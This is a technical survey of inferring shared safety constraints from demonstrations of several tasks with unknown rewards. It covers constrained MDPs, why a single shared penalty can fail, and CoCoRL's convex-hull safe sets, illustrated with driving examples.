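# Inferring shared safety constraints from demonstrations of several tasks with unknown rewards

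## What is being inferred, and from what data?

Shared constraint inference tries to learn safety rules from records of several demonstrators' behaviour. The learning system assumes that all the demonstrators obeyed the same rules and infers those rules from what they did, so that it can later pursue some other goal without breaking them. For example, drivers at a junction have different destinations and some are in a hurry, but nearly all of them stay in lane and keep a certain distance from the car in front. With enough recordings, an observer could try to work out these common rules without knowing where any of the drivers was going.

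Researchers infer safety constraints from demonstrations because people find safety rules hard to write down. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot. Someone who asks it to make toast or clean the dishes also expects it not to break the plates, but is unlikely to think of saying so.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the driving case to its basic elements. Each of k demonstrators has a different reward, which is a numerical score for what that demonstrator wants, and the learner sees none of them. One set of constraints applies to everybody. The learner then receives a new reward, say for going straight on when every recorded driver turned, and has to score well on it while respecting the unstated constraints.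 Each reward function pursued in an environment counts as one task.

### Rewards, costs and thresholds

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, usually models the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition model $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the chance of each next state (the dynamics), a distribution over starting states, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its discounted return is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less:

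$$G_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds cost functions $c_1,\dots,c_n$ and thresholds $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$. A cost function is a charge per step, and its threshold is the most that may accumulate in expectation. A policy satisfies constraint $j$ if

$$J_j(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, c_j(s_t,a_t)\right] \le \xi_j$$

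The policies that satisfy every constraint make up the true safe set, $\mathcal{F}$. In the driving case, one cost might be 1 for each moment spent within ten metres of the car ahead and 0 otherwise, and the threshold would cap the expected discounted total. In control engineering papers, "cost" usually means instead the quantity that a demonstrator minimises, so a "known cost function" in a robotics paper is a known reward in CMDP terms.

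A CMDP constraint sets a threshold on expected cost, so some journeys may exceed the threshold provided that others stay below it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls such a constraint soft. If costs are never negative and the threshold is zero, no journey may incur any cost, and the constraint is hard. Much of the literature considers only hard constraints, often given as a list of forbidden states. A single visit by a safe driver is enough to show that a state is allowed under a hard constraint, but under a soft one it shows only that visiting the state that much, together with everything else the driver did, kept the expected cost within the threshold.

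The learner is given a CMDP without its reward, cost functions or thresholds, along with policies $\pi_1^*,\dots,\pi_k^*$, all of which lie in $\mathcal{F}$. Each policy $\pi_i^*$ is meant to maximize an unknown reward $r_i$ but may be suboptimal. The number of constraints is also unknown. Given a new reward $r_{\text{eval}}$, the learner should find a policy $\pi$ in $\mathcal{F}$ with a high return $G_{r_{\text{eval}}}(\pi)$.

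### Occupancy measures and feature expectations

Policies are awkward objects to compare, and most of the theory replaces them with a simpler summary. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often, in expectation and with discounting, the policy takes each action in each state:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi\big[\text{state } s \text{ and action } a \text{ at step } t\big]$$

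Here $\Pr_\pi$ is the probability when the agent follows $\pi$. Take a discount factor of 0.9 and a driver who brakes at a particular spot at steps 0 and 2 and never again. The entry for braking at that spot is $1 + 0.9^2 = 1.81$. (Some authors multiply everything by $1-\gamma$, which makes the entries sum to one.)

The return follows from this table by multiplication and addition. The expected reward at step $t$ is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the reward of the pair times the probability that the pair occurs at that step. Adding up over time with discounts, and collecting the terms that belong to the same pair, gives

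$$G_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a), \qquad J_j(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, c_j(s,a)$$

Return and cost are therefore linear in the occupancy measure. They are not linear in the policy, as Liu and colleagues point out, because changing what an agent does in one state also changes which states it reaches later. If an agent tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between two policies and follows the chosen one to the end, its occupancy measure is the average of the two policies' occupancy measures. By linearity, its return and each of its costs are also averages of the two policies' values.

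A table with an entry for every state and action is out of the question for a car with a continuous position and speed. Researchers then describe each moment by a list of $d$ features, $\mathbf{f}(s,a)$, such as speed, heading or an indicator for leaving the road. The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted totals of these features, written as a vector:

$$\mathbf{f}(\pi) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{f}(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

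Suppose each cost is a weighted sum of the features, $c_j(s,a) = \phi_j^\top \mathbf{f}(s,a)$. Then $J_j(\pi) = \phi_j^\top \mathbf{f}(\pi)$, so each policy corresponds to a point $\mathbf{f}(\pi)$ in a $d$-dimensional space, and each constraint is a flat boundary with the permitted points on one side. A reward that is a weighted sum of the same features corresponds to a direction in that space, and policies with higher returns lie further along it.

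In a finite problem, assuming linear costs loses no generality, because one can use a separate indicator feature for each state-action pair, which recovers the occupancy measure. In a continuous problem the assumption is restrictive, because somebody has to choose the features, and a rule that depends on something they left out, such as the weather, can't be represented. Lindner and colleagues need linear costs throughout but linear rewards only for their convergence proofs. Kim and colleagues sum rewards and costs over a fixed number of steps without discounting, which preserves linearity.

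Real data consist of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. The learner estimates a demonstrator's feature expectations by averaging the discounted feature totals over that demonstrator's trajectories. To do this, it must know which trajectories came from the same demonstrator, but it doesn't need to be told what the demonstrator wanted.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

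Constraint inference is related to an older problem, inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Many rewards fit the same behaviour; a reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that imitation can succeed even if the learner never identifies the true reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a policy with the demonstrator's feature expectations achieves the same return whatever the weights are. Later algorithms differ mainly in how they choose among the rewards that fit. In inverse constraint learning, as *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025)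 defines it, the reward is given and the task is to recover the constraint. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the reverse problem, in which the constraints are given and the reward is unknown.

### Why one task says little about the constraint

Behaviour that never appears in the demonstrations may be forbidden or merely unrewarding. If every recorded driver turns left, for example, the road straight ahead may be closed, or it may lead nowhere these drivers wanted to go, and the recordings look the same in both cases.

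Knowing the reward makes constraints easier to infer. If the drivers turned when going straight would have brought them home sooner, something probably stopped them. Kim and colleagues build their method on the inference that what the reward-maximising policy would do and the demonstrator does not do is likely to be forbidden. Even so, a demonstration can be compatible with many constraints. Liu and colleagues draw a small grid with one demonstrated path and several forbidden regions, all compatible with that path. A barrier along the central row explains why the demonstrator took the longer way round. Barriers along the top and bottom rows have little influence on the path, so the demonstration can hardly confirm or exclude them.

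Many algorithms reward the learner for keeping its behaviour somewhat random, which biases the inference towards the most restrictive of these constraints. The randomness leads the learner to visit every reachable state occasionally. Kim and colleagues explain that a procedure looking for the constraint that best separates learner from demonstrator then does best by forbidding every state the demonstrator did not visit. Such a constraint fits the original task perfectly but is nearly useless for a new one, which will often require visiting other states.

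Demonstrations of additional tasks provide two kinds of evidence. The first is coverage, which shows what the constraints allow. For example, a driver who goes straight on shows that the rules permit going straight on. The second is sacrifice, where a constraint stops a demonstrator from obtaining more reward. Such a constraint is called binding, and the demonstrator's behaviour shows where its limit lies. A driver who would have kept thirty metres of distance anyway doesn't reveal whether the rule requires ten or twenty. A learner needs some idea of what the demonstrator wanted to recognise a sacrifice, but it can use coverage without knowing anything about the rewards. Much of the difference between the methods stems from this difference in what the learner must know.

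Demonstrations can also leave parts of the environment uncovered. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, simulated two kinds of traveller on a six-by-six grid, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks, with water forbidden to both. From twenty unlabelled routes, their method, MOCI, correctly inferred that water was forbidden, but it also marked as forbidden some ordinary cells that neither kind of traveller had any reason to enter. MOCI considers only cells that no route crosses, and it bans a cell when doing so makes the observed routes sufficiently more probable. Banning a harmless cell can meet this test because it removes competing routes.

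### How much the learner knows about the rewards

The least demanding methods require no knowledge of the rewards. One is CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), by Lindner and colleagues. It permits only policies whose feature expectations are mixtures of those of safe demonstrators, so it relies only on how well the demonstrations cover safe behavior.

In the intermediate case, the reward is known up to parameters, meaning that the learner has its formula but not all the numbers in it. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) can solve for the missing numbers together with the parameters of the constraint. MOCI also belongs here, because it is given the types of terrain that might matter to a traveller and has to estimate how much each type matters to different travellers while sorting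 the routes into groups.

MT-ICL (multi-task inverse constraint learning), the method of Kim and colleagues, requires the reward function of each task as well as the demonstrations. It finds one constraint for all the tasks by playing learners against an adversary that picks the constraint. The first method for shared constraints, presented in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018), also requires known rewards, as does much of the current work. For example, *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) assumes a known reward in its main setting and covers the unknown case only in an appendix.

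Liu and colleagues explain why researchers often assume the reward is known. Different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour, so fixing the reward removes one source of ambiguity. This assumption is reasonable in a robotics laboratory, where engineers set the tasks, but harder to justify for passing motorists, whose reward functions nobody knows.

| Method | Demonstrators' rewards | Dynamics | What comes out |
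|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues, 2018 | known | known | a set of unsafe states or feature values |
| Kim and colleagues (MT-ICL) | known | unknown, open to trial and error | one cost function for all tasks |
| Chou and colleagues, 2020 | known up to parameters | known | constraint parameters, with regions guaranteed safe or unsafe |
| Shah and colleagues (MOCI) | known features, unknown weights | known | a list of forbidden states and a set of weights per group |
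| Lindner and colleagues (CoCoRL) | unknown | unknown, open to trial and error | a set of permitted feature expectations |

### Recovering the cost, recovering the safe set, acting safely

Papers on constraint inference have different aims, the most ambitious of which is to recover the cost function itself. The function can be recovered at best up to scale, since doubling both the cost and its threshold leaves the same policies safe. Recovering it also requires the learner to know the cost of states it may never have reason to enter. Kim and colleagues consider this goal too strong and, on realistic problems, a distraction.

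One can instead infer only the safe set, meaning which policies the constraints allow. Some methods approach its boundary from outside and others from inside. The 2018 method of Chou and colleagues recovers a guaranteed part of the unsafe set, but a planner that avoids only that part may still encounter a danger that no demonstration revealed. CoCoRL yields an inner approximation, an inferred safe set that lies wholly inside the true one. A planner that stays within it avoids such dangers but may miss good options. In their 2020 paper, Chou and colleagues compute guaranteed parts of both the safe and unsafe sets, so a query about a state can return safe, unsafe or undecided.

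The practical aim is to act safely on new tasks and still get something done. The second half of that sentence is needed. In the driving simulation of Lindner and colleagues, the fallback for cases in which the optimiser finds no permitted policy is a controller that stops before the intersection. It is perfectly safe and earns a return of zero. To measure what caution costs, they define policy regret, the reward lost on a new task by optimising over the inferred safe set $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$ and not over the true one:

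$$\mathcal{R}(r,\hat{\mathcal{F}}) = \max_{\pi \in \mathcal{F}} G_r(\pi) - \max_{\pi \in \hat{\mathcal{F}}} G_r(\pi)$$

Regret is never negative for an inner approximation. If the inferred set contains unsafe policies, regret can fall to zero or below just because violating the constraints yields more reward, so low regret is a good result only when there is separate evidence of safety.

A learner that knew the cost function and threshold would only need to plan to achieve the other two aims. But a learner can act safely and well on every task it is likely to meet without knowing large parts of the constraint, which is why methods with quite different outputs can compete on the same new tasks.

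### From a shared reward to a shared constraint

The idea of separating what a person wants in one task from what they care about in every task is slightly older than its application to constraints. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits a person's reward into a known part that belongs to the task, such as completing a parallel parking manoeuvre, and an unknown part that the person brings to every task, such as courtesy towards pedestrians. The paper notes that a single task can never identify the unknown part, because infinitely many reward functions lead to the same behaviour in it. The agent either chooses its own tasks or receives a demonstration whenever it makes a serious mistake. The tasks share a term in the reward rather than a constraint, so an agent can trade it off against other rewards.

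Chou and colleagues posed the problem of inferring constraints from demonstrations in 2018. They objected to treating a constraint as a penalty because, when a demonstrator swerves, it becomes unclear whether the purpose was to avoid the penalty, to do better on the rest of the objective, or both. To avoid this ambiguity, they assumed that the reward was known. They could then treat any trajectory that would have scored better than an optimal demonstration, while obeying every known constraint, as a violation of the unknown one.

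Their work came from optimal control and depended on known dynamics. A separate line of work in machine learning grew from a 2020 paper in which Scobee and Sastry looked for the forbidden states that make one demonstrator's behaviour most probable under a known reward. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still find the field divided this way. The control methods need few demonstrations but typically require the equations of motion, while the learning methods don't need the equations but often require a lot of exploration, some of it unsafe.

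The two methods of 2023 introduced the multi-task problem to the learning literature within months of each other. Lindner and colleagues, who circulated their paper that May and published it the following year, assumed no knowledge of the rewards. Kim and colleagues assumed known rewards, which let them represent the constraint with a neural network and use ordinary reinforcement learning instead of specialised solvers. Lindner and colleagues argued that known rewards are often unrealistic outside simple cases such as basic highway driving. Kim and colleagues replied that a learner confined to mixtures of demonstrated behaviour cannot generalise in any meaningful way and might do very badly on a new task. That criticism is strongest when the demonstrations are few or similar, since their mixtures then cover only a small part of what is safe.

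## Why can a single penalty shared by all tasks fail?

The simplest way to use demonstrations of several tasks is to model the shared rules as a penalty instead of as constraints. Suppose demonstrator $i$ maximises $r_i(s,a) + \hat{c}(s,a)$, where $r_i$ is that demonstrator's own reward and $\hat{c}$ is a penalty common to all demonstrators, negative wherever the shared rules discourage a state-action pair. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can estimate $\hat{c}$. For a new task with reward $r_{\text{eval}}$, the learner maximises $r_{\text{eval}} + \hat{c}$ with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, without choosing a threshold or solving a CMDP.

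This approach also seems to need less data. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived upper bounds on the samples needed to learn from a single task. Ignoring constants, the bound for a learned cost function is $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times as large as the bound for a learned penalty, or 100 times as large when $\gamma = 0.9$. The extra samples are used to estimate which of the actions the demonstrator avoided would have brought more reward, since only those actions need a cost.

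### Three ways to learn the penalty

Lindner and colleagues built three versions of this approach to compare with CoCoRL. The first, Average IRL, infers a separate reward $\hat{r}_i$ for each demonstrator and adds the mean of these to the new reward. Averaging is meant to cancel the task-specific rewards and leave the shared penalty, but this works only if the task-specific rewards average to zero. In their gridworld, they do not, because all the demonstrators value the same goal cells at about 1. The average therefore still rewards the learner for visiting the old goals after the goals have moved.

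Shared Reward IRL represents each inferred reward as $\hat{r}_i + \hat{c}$ and learns both parts at once. Known Reward IRL is given the true $r_i$ and learns only $\hat{c}$, so it uses information that CoCoRL does not.

The main implementation of all three uses maximum entropy IRL, which assumes that people choose better options more often, but with some randomness. The task part and the shared part are weighted sums of the features, with weights $\theta_i$ and $\phi$. The algorithm goes through the demonstrators in turn, computes the learner's policy $\hat{\pi}$ under the current reward, and corrects the weights by the remaining gap in feature expectations:

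$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \alpha_\theta\,[\mathbf{f}(\pi_i^*) - \mathbf{f}(\hat{\pi})], \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi + \alpha_\phi\,[\mathbf{f}(\pi_i^*) - \mathbf{f}(\hat{\pi})]$$

Setting the step size $\alpha_\phi$ to zero gives Average IRL. Fixing each $\theta_i$ at its known value and setting $\alpha_\theta$ to zero gives Known Reward IRL. If both step sizes are positive, the result is Shared Reward IRL.

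In Shared Reward IRL, the demonstrations only determine the sum $\theta_i + \phi$, so subtracting the same vector from every task part $\theta_i$ and adding it to the shared part $\phi$ leaves the fit unchanged. Since both parts start at zero and the update rule gives them the same corrections, $\phi$ always equals $(\alpha_\phi/\alpha_\theta)\sum_i \theta_i$. The supposedly shared penalty is therefore the average of the task parts, multiplied by a factor that depends on the programmer's choice of step sizes. Known Reward IRL doesn't have this ambiguity, so it is the fairest test of a shared penalty.

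### A perfect fit can still be unsafe

Lindner and colleagues prove two negative results with the same example. It has one state, two actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, and a discount factor of 0, so only the first step counts. One cost function assigns 1 to $a_1$ only, the other assigns 1 to $a_2$ only, and each has a threshold of 1/2. A safe policy can therefore choose each action with probability at most 1/2.

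Let $p$ be the probability of choosing $a_1$. The constraints require $p \le 1/2$ and $1-p \le 1/2$, so $p = 1/2$. The true safe set contains only one policy, tossing a fair coin, and every safe demonstrator follows it whatever the reward.

An IRL algorithm looks for a reward $\hat{r}$ that makes the coin toss optimal. The return is

$$p\,\hat{r}(a_1) + (1-p)\,\hat{r}(a_2),$$

which is a straight line in $p$. It can have its maximum at $p = 1/2$ only if the line is flat, so the two actions must have equal rewards. But then every policy is optimal, including the one that always takes $a_1$ and incurs a cost of 1 against a threshold of 1/2.

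This proves the paper's Proposition 1, that in some CMDPs any reward IRL could infer from an optimal demonstrator also makes some unsafe policy optimal. This happens because an MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas in some CMDPs every optimal policy is randomized.

The problem identified in Proposition 1 is limited on its own, because the coin toss is still among the optimal policies. A maximum entropy learner would choose it, since such a learner gives equal probability to equally rewarded actions. The problem becomes serious when the same penalty has to work with more than one reward.

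### Two tasks with no common penalty

Proposition 2 keeps the same constraints and adds two demonstrators with known rewards. Writing the value of $a_1$ first, the rewards are $r_1 = (1,1)$ and $r_2 = (0,1)$. Both demonstrators toss the coin, since nothing else is safe. For a common penalty to explain them, it has to make the two actions equally attractive in both tasks:

$$1 + \hat{c}(a_1) = 1 + \hat{c}(a_2) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0 + \hat{c}(a_1) = 1 + \hat{c}(a_2)$$

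The first equation requires the two penalties to be equal and the second requires them to differ by 1, so no function satisfies both. Two demonstrators can therefore be optimal under the same constraints even though no single penalty makes both optimal. This can happen even when the learner knows both rewards exactly, and more data or a better optimiser would not help.

Known Reward IRL would settle on a compromise here. A maximum entropy learner takes $a_2$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is how much more reward $a_2$ gives than $a_1$, net of the penalty. The corrections from the two tasks balance when the penalty makes $a_2$ worse by 1/2 relative to $a_1$. The learner then takes $a_1$ about 62% of the time on the first task and $a_2$ about 62% of the time on the second, so it breaks a different constraint on each.

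### A price is not a limit

A penalty subtracts reward for each unit of risky behaviour, while a threshold limits how much of that behaviour is allowed. A fixed fine for each minute of speeding will deter a driver who has little to gain from it, but a driver who is about to miss a flight may gladly pay the fine.

To maximise $G_r(\pi)$ subject to $J(\pi) \le \xi$, one can maximise $G_r(\pi) - \lambda J(\pi)$ for a suitable $\lambda \ge 0$, called a Lagrange multiplier. Yue and colleagues restate the standard conditions for this, which are that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy stays strictly below the threshold. The right multiplier is roughly the extra reward that a slightly looser threshold would bring, so it depends on the task. Doubling all the rewards doubles the multiplier, although the same policies remain safe.

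A single shared penalty can fail even when some policy stays strictly below every threshold, which no policy does in the coin-toss example. If we drop the limit on $a_1$ and keep the limit of 1/2 on $a_2$, two demonstrators with rewards $(0,1)$ and $(0,3)$, which differ only in scale, both take $a_2$ exactly half the time. Explaining the first demonstrator requires a penalty of exactly 1 on $a_2$, and explaining the second requires exactly 3. With a penalty of 1, the second learner always takes $a_2$. With a penalty of 3, the first learner never takes $a_2$ and gives up a return of 1/2 that it could have earned safely.

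In Lindner and colleagues' driving simulation, the learned penalties led to more violations on a new task, and they suspect the penalties were no longer the right size. Yue and colleagues prove that a change in the reward or the dynamics can offset a penalty learned elsewhere and make the resulting policy unsafe.

Hard constraints are easier to enforce with a shared penalty, because safe demonstrators never do the forbidden thing and the penalty doesn't have to produce an exact amount of it. In a finite problem with bounded rewards, one sufficiently large penalty works for every task, but the demonstrations don't show how large it has to be. If a forbidden shortcut was worth 5 to the demonstrators, any penalty above 5 explains why they avoided it, but a penalty of 6 will not stop a learner to whom the shortcut is worth 50.

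*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) argues that, for a single task, a separate multiplier $\lambda$ is unnecessary. If the set of candidate cost functions includes every positive multiple of each candidate, choosing a cost function $c$ and then a multiplier $\lambda$ is the same as choosing $\lambda c$ directly. The learner can therefore fold $\lambda$ into $c$ and run ordinary IRL, which did as well as or better than the more complicated methods in the paper's benchmarks.

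Their theorem doesn't conflict with Proposition 2, because a single demonstrator has only one multiplier to fold into the penalty. In the example with rewards $(0,1)$ and $(0,3)$, the learner would have to fold both 1 and 3 into the same function. Even a penalty learned from one task is scaled to that task's rewards, so adding it to another task's reward is questionable.

### A separate multiplier for each task

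Kim and colleagues reply to Proposition 2 in a footnote. In their game, the learner on task $i$ maximises $r_i - \lambda_i c$. All tasks share the cost function $c$, but each has its own multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$, so the proposition does not apply. On a new task, the learner keeps the cost function and its limit but searches for a new multiplier, raising it while the cost is above the limit and lowering it while the cost is below.

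The footnote gives no worked case, so this check is independent of both papers. In the coin-toss example, with $c = (0,1)$ and multipliers $\lambda_1 = 0$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$, the adjusted rewards are $(1,1)$ for the first task and $(0,1) - (0,1) = (0,0)$ for the second. Both are constant, so the coin toss is optimal in both tasks and the reply succeeds.

Now add a third demonstrator with reward $(1,0)$, who also has to toss the coin. Making the second and third adjusted rewards flat requires

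$$\lambda_2\,[c(a_2) - c(a_1)] = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda_3\,[c(a_1) - c(a_2)] = 1$$

As multipliers cannot be negative, the second task needs $a_2$ to be the costlier action and the third needs $a_1$ to be. No single cost function can do both, however one scales it. A second cost function solves the problem:

| Reward | Multiplier on cost (1,0) | Multiplier on cost (0,1) | Adjusted reward |
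|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | (1,1) |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 | (0,0) |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | (0,0) |

With several tasks, MT-ICL sets the cost limit at 0. Subtracting the threshold of 1/2 from both entries of $(0,1)$ matches that convention and gives $(-1/2, 1/2)$, which leaves the argument unchanged. If a learner inferred this cost from the first two tasks and then received the third, it would always take $a_1$. The inferred cost would be $-1/2$, which is within the limit, but the learner would be using $a_1$ twice as much as the rules allow.

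This is consistent with the theorems of Kim and colleagues, which assume that one true cost function exists and that the learner's candidates include it. But the assumption matters in practice. The driving simulation of Lindner and colleagues has separate limits on speeding, following too closely, colliding and leaving the road. The speed limit may constrain one driver and the required following distance another, and rescaling a penalty on speed cannot turn it into a penalty on following too closely. One cost function with adjustable multipliers is enough if the same constraint binds in every task, or if several constraints bind in the same proportions across tasks.

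Correct multipliers also leave the tie of Proposition 1 in place, because the adjusted reward is flat and the coin toss scores no higher than any other policy. Kim and colleagues get around this by returning a random mixture of all the policies found while adjusting the multiplier. In the coin-toss example, a learner on the second task would switch between the two actions as the multiplier moved above and below 1, and the mixture could come close to the required even split.

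### Shared "common sense" rewards

Some researchers want a shared reward for its own sake. In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) split each demonstrator's reward into a known task part and an unknown common-sense part, as in Known Reward IRL. For a household robot, the common-sense part might cover handling delicate objects gently, saving electricity and closing cupboard doors. Their method trains a network to distinguish the demonstrators' behaviour from the learners', and uses the component shared by all tasks as the common-sense reward.

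One experiment tested whether a new agent, trained from scratch on the learned reward, would pick up the desired habit. The agent controlled a simulated robot arm, and one of the two habits was moving at a target speed of 0.8. A reward learned from a single task failed even on that task, and its correlation with the true common-sense reward was only 0.18. A reward learned from several target positions within one task worked better on new positions, where the arm reached 82% to 93% of the target speed, but on other tasks the arm reached only 20% to 50%.

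Demonstrations of six different tasks, each with five target positions, gave much better results. On a task outside the training set, the new agent moved at 0.69 on average, compared with 0.81 for the expert and 0.32 for an agent trained on the task reward alone. The correlation rose to 0.88. This is good evidence that using varied tasks helps separate a common habit from the details of any one task.

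The experiment provides little evidence about enforcing limits. The experts had been trained on the sum of a task reward and a common-sense reward, so a shared penalty existed by construction. They also completed every task while moving at the desired speed, so this habit did not make them less successful. The experiment therefore does not show how the agent would behave if a new task gave it a large reward for breaking the habit.

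Glazer and colleagues regard their common-sense reward as more general than a constraint. They treat a hard constraint as a reward of minus infinity on forbidden behaviour, which cannot express mild disapproval, such as not wanting a robot to waste energy. That is a fair point about hard constraints, but a task's reward can outweigh any finite penalty. If the task is valuable enough, a robot with a common-sense reward will use more electricity, which is probably what its owner wants, but it will also accept more collisions.

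More recent work on multi-task IRL pools demonstrations without looking for a common rule. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) recover a separate reward for each person from behaviour in a shared environment. They assume that each person's choice probabilities mix the same small number $k$ of patterns in different proportions. One person's data can then fill gaps in another's, and the demanding part of the computation grows with $k$ rather than with the number of people. They aim to predict how the same people would act if the environment changed, for example how commuters would travel after a train line closed.

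A reward recovered in this way mixes what a person wants with whatever restrained them. In the coin-toss example, all three demonstrators behave identically, so the method would assign them the same flat reward. We could not recover their different wishes from that reward, or the two limits that made them behave alike.

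## How do safe demonstrations yield a safe set when their rewards are unknown?

CoCoRL, the method of Lindner and colleagues, finds the only safe policy in the coin-toss example without estimating any reward, penalty or multiplier. It permits only policies whose feature expectations lie between those of safe demonstrators. All three demonstrators toss a fair coin, so with one indicator feature per action, their feature expectations are all (1/2, 1/2). CoCoRL therefore permits only that point, and a learner given any fourth reward will also toss the coin.

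The convex hull of the demonstrators' points is the set of all points between them. If the points were pins in a board, a rubber band stretched around them would enclose the hull.

### From recordings to a constrained problem

The learner first estimates each demonstrator's feature expectations from the recorded trajectories. It has to combine all of a demonstrator's trips into one estimate, because a CMDP constraint limits an average. Suppose the limit on speeding is 0.2, and a driver's total is 0.4 on half of all trips and 0 on the rest. The driver's average is 0.2, which is within the limit. A learner that treated every trip as a separate demonstrator would add 0.4 to its hull and permit a policy that totals 0.4 on every trip. Treating trips separately would be harmless under hard constraints, because every trip by a safe driver would satisfy them.

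The inferred safe set consists of the policies whose feature expectations are weighted averages of the demonstrators':

$$\hat{\mathcal{F}} = \left\{\pi \;:\; \mathbf{f}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i\, \mathbf{f}(\pi_i^*),\quad \lambda_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i = 1\right\}$$

A reinforcement learning algorithm can't use this definition directly, so the learner rewrites it as a list of constraints. The hull of finitely many points has flat sides, called facets. Each facet lies on a boundary $\mathbf{a}_j^\top \mathbf{x} = b_j$, and the whole hull lies on the side where $\mathbf{a}_j^\top \mathbf{x} \le b_j$. A point belongs to the hull exactly when it satisfies all of these inequalities. The learner therefore turns each facet into a cost function and a threshold:

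$$\hat{c}_j(s,a) = \mathbf{a}_j^\top \mathbf{f}(s,a), \qquad \hat{\xi}_j = b_j$$

By linearity, the expected discounted total of $\hat{c}_j$ under a policy $\pi$ is $\mathbf{a}_j^\top \mathbf{f}(\pi)$, so if $\pi$ meets all the inferred thresholds, $\mathbf{f}(\pi)$ lies in the hull.

The remaining problem is an ordinary CMDP. The learner can use any CMDP algorithm to maximise the new return $G_{r_{\text{eval}}}(\pi)$ subject to the inferred constraints. For a small finite environment with known dynamics, a linear programme over occupancy measures is enough. Otherwise the learner can use constrained reinforcement learning, which finds a policy by trial and error, so CoCoRL doesn't need a transition model. The safety guarantee covers only the final policy, so the trial and error is best done in a simulator.

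The inferred costs describe the sides of the hull and are not estimates of the real costs. The hull may have many more sides than there are rules, or sides that match no rule.

### Why every policy in the hull is safe

Lemma 1 of Lindner and colleagues concerns two safe policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and a third policy $\pi$ whose feature expectations lie on the line between theirs:

$$\mathbf{f}(\pi) = \lambda\,\mathbf{f}(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{f}(\pi_2), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

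The true cost $j$ is a weighted sum of the features, with weights $\phi_j$, so

$$J_j(\pi) = \phi_j^\top \mathbf{f}(\pi) = \lambda J_j(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda) J_j(\pi_2) \le \lambda \xi_j + (1-\lambda)\xi_j = \xi_j$$

The same holds for every constraint, so $\pi$ is safe. Theorem 1 applies this argument to all $k$ demonstrators at once. If $\pi$ is in the hull, then

$$J_j(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i J_j(\pi_i^*) \le \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\,\xi_j = \xi_j$$

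An average of numbers below a threshold is also below it, so the hull is an inner approximation of the true safe set.

The proof assumes only that the demonstrators are safe, the costs are linear in the chosen features, and the feature expectations are exact. It doesn't use the rewards or require the demonstrators to be optimal, so it applies equally to skilled and unskilled drivers, as long as they obey the rules. The learner also doesn't need to know how many constraints there are or which ones limited each driver.

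Every point of the hull also corresponds to some policy, because an agent can choose at random which demonstrator to copy, using the $\lambda_i$ as probabilities. Usually many other policies share the same point, which affects how much the learner can do.

### Speeding and tailgating

Suppose two features measure a driver's expected discounted amounts of speeding and tailgating, and a driver can reach any combination of the two. Suppose also that the true rules limit each feature to 0.2, as in Lindner and colleagues' driving simulation. The true safe set is then a square with corners at (0,0), (0.2,0), (0,0.2) and (0.2,0.2).

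The learner sees three drivers. One never speeds or tailgates and sits at (0,0), one speeds as much as the rules allow and sits at (0.2,0), and one tailgates as much as they allow and sits at (0,0.2). Their hull is a triangle. Writing $x$ for speeding and $y$ for tailgating, its three facets are

$$-x \le 0, \qquad -y \le 0, \qquad x + y \le 0.2$$

The first two inequalities have no effect because nobody can speed or tailgate by a negative amount. The third limits speeding and tailgating to a combined total of 0.2, although no actual rule limits them jointly.

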